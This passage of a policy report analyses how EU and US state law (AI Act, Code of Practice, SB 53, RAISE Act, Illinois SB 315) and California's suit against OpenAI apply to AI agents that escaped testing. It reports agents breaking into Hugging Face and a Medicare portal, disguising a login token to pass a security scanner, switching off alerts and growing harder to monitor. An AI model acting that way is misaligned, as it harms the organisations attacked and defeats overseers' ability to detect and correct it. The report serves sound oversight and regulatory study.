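The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect the whole EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

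- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test a model with the tools and surrounding software it might have in use, which means testing it as an agent where relevant. The Code also lists collusion with other AI systems as something to consider.

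After release, signatories have to keep gathering evidence, for example from users' feedback and incident reports, to check whether the model's risks remain acceptable. A developer may learn from this evidence that customers' agents are following a new kind of planted instruction, but the developer does not have to watch the bank's agent as it acts.

The Code's deadlines for a first incident report resemble those in Article 73, with an extra category for cybersecurity.

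| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, affecting people in several countries | 2 days | No separate category |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including an attack by the model | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
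| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

All these periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its system's part in it. After recording the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government. If a European portal had been the target and the Code had applied, OpenAI should have sent the Commission a first report within five days. But the time OpenAI took to find the intrusion, up to 54 days, would not have counted towards that deadline. A company with a poor monitor can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident two months after it happened.

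This has already been a problem for the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents. She added that the Commission had learned of some from the press, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to detect incidents within a set time, or to prove that the monitor works, would address this better than a shorter reporting deadline.

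### What the Commission can demand

Until August 2026, the Commission could not compel developers to let it examine a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of that May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access, while OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Since August 2, the Commission has had four powers over developers of general-purpose models, and it exercises them largely through its AI Office.

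| Article | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and other information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access, as well as for breaking the underlying rules, so the first two powers are backed by the threat of a fine.

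The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation. It may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and must give reasons and a deadline.

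An evaluation could thus go well beyond what a customer can see, and the developer could not choose the assessors, although it does choose embedded evaluators. The main uncertainty for monitoring is whether the access to the model that Article 92 provides for would reveal that staff had dismissed an alert, as OpenAI's did in June. The Commission could ask for the alert records under Article 91, but it would have to know enough to ask for them. Article 92 does not mention a right to interview employees.

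The Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. This condition protects developers from orders based on rumour, but the Commission could not respond to a fast-moving incident as quickly as a bank can freeze an account.

### From questions to a likely investigation

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set covered safety, including independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Virkkunen said in October that this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, and that about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną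 inteligencją* reports that the Commission also enclosed guidance on how external evaluations should work.

The Commission then turned to the summer's intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

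In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the replies arrived on November 24.

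Almost five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its four powers. That is slow compared with how fast an agent acts, but not unreasonable for a case that could end in a large fine. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups urge the EU to follow up with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

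### Models that escape during testing

The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the test incidents outside the Act's scope. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but said they do if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

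Under the official's interpretation, the Commission could punish an escape but do little to prevent one, because it would have no authority over a sandbox until an agent had broken out of it. Article 55 may offer a better basis for oversight, since it requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources similarly argue that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

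The two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case may also need different treatment. Customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI would find it hard to claim that all testing of Sol took place before release. The unreleased research model is the harder case for the Commission. If the exemption covers it, a developer could keep its most dangerous model internal and avoid much of the Act, at least until something went wrong.

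### Assessing an agent that keeps changing

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more general objection to the Act, which would remain even if the Commission won that dispute. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. Agents fit none of these assumptions well. The provider of a high-risk system must assess and document it before anyone uses it, but the bank may later connect new tools, and the agent may build up a memory of earlier cases.

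Suppose the overdraft agent remembers past applications and gradually becomes stricter with self-employed customers. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Nobody edited this agent, and it is unclear whether its drift would count as one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

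That conclusion applies only to agents whose behaviour changes "untraceably". A bank that stored the agent's memory with each decision, and regularly gave the agent the same set of test applications, could see when its behaviour had changed. Better monitoring would therefore allow some agents to comply with the law. Nannini and colleagues also recommend that a provider begin by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The bank could use this list to identify which actions need a blocking check.

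### Duties without the means to fulfil them

Like Reed and colleagues, Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the companies responsible for an agent know too little about the model inside it. They also say that the model's developer cannot foresee the tools and settings that each customer will add.

The Omnibus partly addressed the related case in which the bank gives a supplier's general-purpose agent a high-risk job, such as deciding on overdrafts. The bank then becomes the provider, and the original supplier must give it adequate technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow technical access for testing. However, the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers should not adapt its agent for high-risk uses. Many suppliers will presumably add such a sentence to their terms.

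The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a supplier that advertised its agent to lenders could not avoid the high-risk classification by banning credit decisions in its terms of service.

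The person assigned to oversee the agent also has more responsibility than control. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also warn that risk management suffers when companies pass responsibility to users who lack practical control. At the bank, an employee might have a stop button and the formal authority to use it, but see only decisions the agent has already made. If the agent discriminated for months, the bank could blame that employee for failing to stop it.

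Article 26 offers some protection because it requires the bank to give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support. An employee who had no usable alerts could argue that the bank had failed in this duty. But Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning may teach agents to evade oversight, and training the overseer does little about an agent that hides its actions.

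### Authorities and their capacity

Enforcement is also divided. The AI Office supervises models, systems built by the company that made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the bank's own agent discriminated because of a fault in the model, the financial supervisor would investigate the agent, the AI Office would investigate the model, and each would need information from the other. Gardhouse and colleagues think this division could delay intervention.

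They also doubt that governments have enough technical expertise or money, and say existing oversight is too intermittent for agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The open letter adds that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. This seems the most urgent criticism, because a right to inspect source code has little value if the authority lacks people who can read it, although the power to appoint outside experts should help.

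The Commission's guidance answers only some of this. Its help desk has confirmed that an agent will normally count as an AI system containing at least one general-purpose model, but described its views on agents as preliminary. The draft guidelines clarify which agents are high-risk, but not how closely a deployer must watch them. Guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft eight weeks later. In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, was still discussing whether to advise on agents or AI companions.

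## United States law: incident reports, audits and the California suit against OpenAI

Congress has not passed a general AI law like the EU's, so American developers' duties to regulators come mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois each have a law for companies that train the most powerful models. All three require these companies to report certain incidents, and Illinois also requires an annual audit from 2028. But the laws are narrow, and when California sued OpenAI over its agents in November 2026, it used older laws on business practices and public nuisance.

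### What developers have to disclose

California and New York define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank that runs an account-opening agent on a rented model has not trained a model on this scale, so it owes no report under these laws, regardless of what the agent does.

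The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 therefore clearly covers models used only inside the company, whereas how far the EU's AI Act covers them is disputed.

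A summary of a risk assessment contains far less than a monitor's records. SB 53 does not require a developer to run a monitor, keep traces or hand over alerts. But a developer that promises in its framework to monitor all its internal agents must keep that promise or risk a penalty, so a vague framework is the safest legally. To limit vagueness, New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can also make rules, which might settle how much detail about monitoring is enough.

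Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, follows the same model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists risks from internal use among the subjects a framework must cover, and a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft gives the reporting deadlines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
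| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from learning of the incident |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agents used only inside the company | Covered | Covered | Covered |
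| Access to monitoring records | None routinely | None routinely | An auditor may need some |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses in the California and New York laws mention only large developers. Even for large developers, the penalties are small compared with the EU's maximum fines.

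SB 53 gives no authority the power to stop an agent. New York's law comes closest, because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a developer with a current statement could keep operating a dangerous agent. The Illinois remedies described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* are civil penalties, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

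The laws are better on redaction. California and New York let a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but the developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms than these when they reviewed OpenAI's monitor.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

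Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Illinois law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this audit as a step from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

How much an audit reveals about a monitor will depend largely on the developer's framework. If the developer promises to monitor 99% of internal agents' sessions, an auditor can ask for the records and count them. If it promises "appropriate monitoring", almost any monitor will pass. Checking a developer only against its own framework is similar to the mistake Knight Capital's compliance staff made when they checked only the controls the firm already had. The developer also hires the auditor, so it chooses who assesses it, as it does with embedded evaluators.

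Two California measures of September 2026 concern assessors. SB 813 deals with private verifiers, and AB 1405 with a register of auditors. A register would help a regulator check an auditor's identity and perhaps whether it has a conflict of interest, but registration does not give an auditor access to a developer's alert records. For private verifiers, as for Apollo and METR, much would depend on the terms of access.

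### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer's monitor flags one of the developer's internal agents. While repairing software, the agent found a supplier's password and used it to read files on the supplier's servers. Staff have confirmed the alert by 10 a.m. The break-in has injured nobody and cost the supplier nothing.

The developer has to report this only if it is a "critical safety incident". California and New York define four kinds:

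- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- Harm results when a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

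The break-in is arguably a loss of control, but it injured nobody, so it does not fit the third kind of incident, and it is far too small to fit the second. The agent also did not deceive anyone at the developer. So neither California nor New York would require a report. Illinois probably would not either, because its SB 315 begins its definition of catastrophic risk in the same way. SB 53 also does not require the developer to warn the supplier, although other laws might, for example if the files contained personal data.

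The answer could change if the agent had also disguised the password to get it past the developer's security scanner, as OpenAI's long-running model did with a login token. That would be deception against the developer's controls during ordinary work. The developer would then have to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it might reasonably conclude that a few files at a supplier did not. If it decided at 10 a.m. that the test was met, it would have to report to New York and Illinois by 10 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and to California by March 16. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach must be reported whether or not the model deceived anyone, and the first report would be due by March 6.

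In California and New York, the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If the agent had taken over a hospital's computers but nobody had been harmed yet, a literal reading would require an urgent report only if the agent had also deceived its developer. A court might read the rule more broadly, but a company deciding whether to report on the first night would have only the text to go on.

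The definition is narrow because SB 53 is about catastrophes, and an emergency office that received a report of every misused password could develop the same alert fatigue as a programmer approving commands. But an authority learns from near misses that a catastrophe is becoming more likely. On the published facts, OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal probably fell outside the definition too, since it injured nobody. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in California, so the supplier could submit its own report. However, it would first have to notice the break-in, and the office is required to review only developers' reports.

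### The allegations against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks. The claims described below are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

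The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

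California claims that the attack was the "predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth first, while OpenAI had described it as "unprecedented". Both descriptions could be accurate, since hundreds of agents had not attacked a company together before. The three earlier warnings in OpenAI's own report are probably the state's best evidence. The claim about OpenAI's culture will be harder to prove, because the company has published almost nothing about why staff let the work continue.

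The complaint also conflicts with OpenAI's August report on how the company learned that it had lost control. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned this only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, while the report credits an alert from one of OpenAI's own security tools. If the state is right, OpenAI's monitoring played no part in the discovery.

The best-known allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known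 incidents" could suggest 80 similar attacks. An agent that opened one forbidden web page might count the same as 700 agents breaking into a company. Interpreting the figure requires knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control, how serious each case was and how many test runs it searched.

The state says OpenAI has refused to provide those details. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

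Pusateri also said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has identified. This objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions by their own systems, and Johnson reports that METR told Congress many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. But it supports suing more companies, or adopting a general rule, more than it defends what OpenAI did.

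### Legal grounds and remedies

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the state's Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so claims under it can be based on breaches of other laws. Relying on older laws makes sense if few or none of the 80 incidents met SB 53's narrow definition.

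The unfair competition claim is based partly on what OpenAI told the public. The state has to show that those statements were misleading, which depends on their exact wording. For example, OpenAI's March claim about how much it monitored applied only to coding agents. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had suppressed alerts, and its later research on models becoming harder to supervise.

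A public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. This looks like the harder claim, because the known attacks harmed a handful of organisations and the feared harm to power grids and hospitals has not occurred. But if a court waited for that harm to occur, it could do little to prevent it.

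The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its testing safe. It also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired unfairly, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. There are two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be

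80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer who had read a misleading statement.

The court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents. He also said that discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of events. OpenAI might have to hand over the alert records and staff messages that its embedded evaluators are not due to see. But much of that evidence might stay confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public learned anything from it.

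### The FTC, Congress and the fight over state laws

An official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, is investigating the whole industry. Detrow and Myrow warn that such investigations can take years. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its privacy settlements have often required a company to undergo outside assessments for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require regular tests of its monitor. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which keeps the evidence available if they sue later.

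Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. This would give legal force to audits that the White House Accord only encourages. A federal law could also override state laws, which is called preemption. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the plan out of the final bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

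Companies can reasonably complain that one incident could require three state reports with different recipients and deadlines. California and New York have partly prepared for a national system by letting their offices accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though New York would still receive a copy. A federal law that removed the state duties without replacing them would be much worse for monitoring than the present arrangement, because no American authority would be entitled to a report. Such a law might still allow California's lawsuit to continue, depending on its wording, because the suit rests on laws that apply to every business.

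### The incentive not to look

Much of California's case relies on information from OpenAI. The company supplied the figure of 80 incidents, investigated the July attack and disclosed that its agents had switched off alerts. A developer that had never searched its old test runs would have had fewer incidents to admit, so other companies' lawyers may advise against such searches.

A company that considers only its own interests gains from finding an incident if

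B + r × M > L

where B is what it saves by fixing the problem early, r is the probability that outsiders would otherwise discover the incident, M is what their discovery would cost the company, and L is the legal cost of having the incident on record. This assumes that a company that finds the incident first avoids M. Say, with invented figures, that B is $100,000, M is $5 million and L is $1 million. If outsiders would discover one incident in ten, looking is worth $600,000 to the company and costs it $1 million, so it is better off not knowing. If they would discover one in five, looking is worth $1.1 million and the company should do it.

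As in the EU, reporting deadlines do not remove this incentive, because they do not count the time before a company notices an incident. New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's, since a company cannot gain time by delaying its formal decision about what happened, though it can still do so by not investigating. Similarly, a developer that assesses internal-use risks less often has fewer summaries to send to California.

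The problem may be smaller than it looks. The state is suing OpenAI partly for monitoring too little, so ignorance is no defence to that claim. OpenAI has also continued to disclose incidents: in September it adopted a policy of erring towards transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain, and it published the October cases while California was already investigating. However, Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Such delays and omissions are what one would expect if r is an important part of the calculation.

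### Protecting reports and requiring monitors

One answer is to reduce L by protecting companies that report promptly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it does not prevent the attorney general from using a report in court. New York allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, which Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, read as softening liability. This gives companies little incentive to report, since they could probably make the same argument without reporting.

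Other industries have stronger protections. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and if they report within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure keeps companies' mandatory reports out of evidence but leaves the underlying logs available to courts.

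The 2022 law's approach seems the better model for AI. It protects the report but leaves the conduct open to penalties, so California could learn about an incident within days and still sue over it. Full immunity would be too generous to a company that let its agents continue after three warnings, since the company could avoid penalties just by reporting the result. But the narrower protection reduces L only a little, because a lawyer who has read the report knows which logs to ask for. A legislature could add a lower maximum penalty for incidents that a company discovers on its own and reports quickly and fully.

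Another answer is to increase r. Agent identifiers would make it easier for a victim to trace an intrusion, and employees could tell the authorities what their company has not. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for the risks of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators, which is unfortunate given the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed safety staff in October. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that SB 315 also creates confidential channels and protections for employees who raise concerns.

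The most direct answer is a legal duty to monitor, like the one trading firms already have. A company that failed to monitor would then be breaking the law even if nobody ever found an incident. The duty would have to include a measure of the monitor's quality, or companies could comply with a cheap monitor that rarely flags anything. Test cases from outside the company could provide that measure, and the Illinois audits would be a natural place to use them if the law required it. A state could also make the lower penalty for prompt reports depend on passing that test, so that a company with a poor monitor could not get the reduction by reporting the few incidents it happened to notice.
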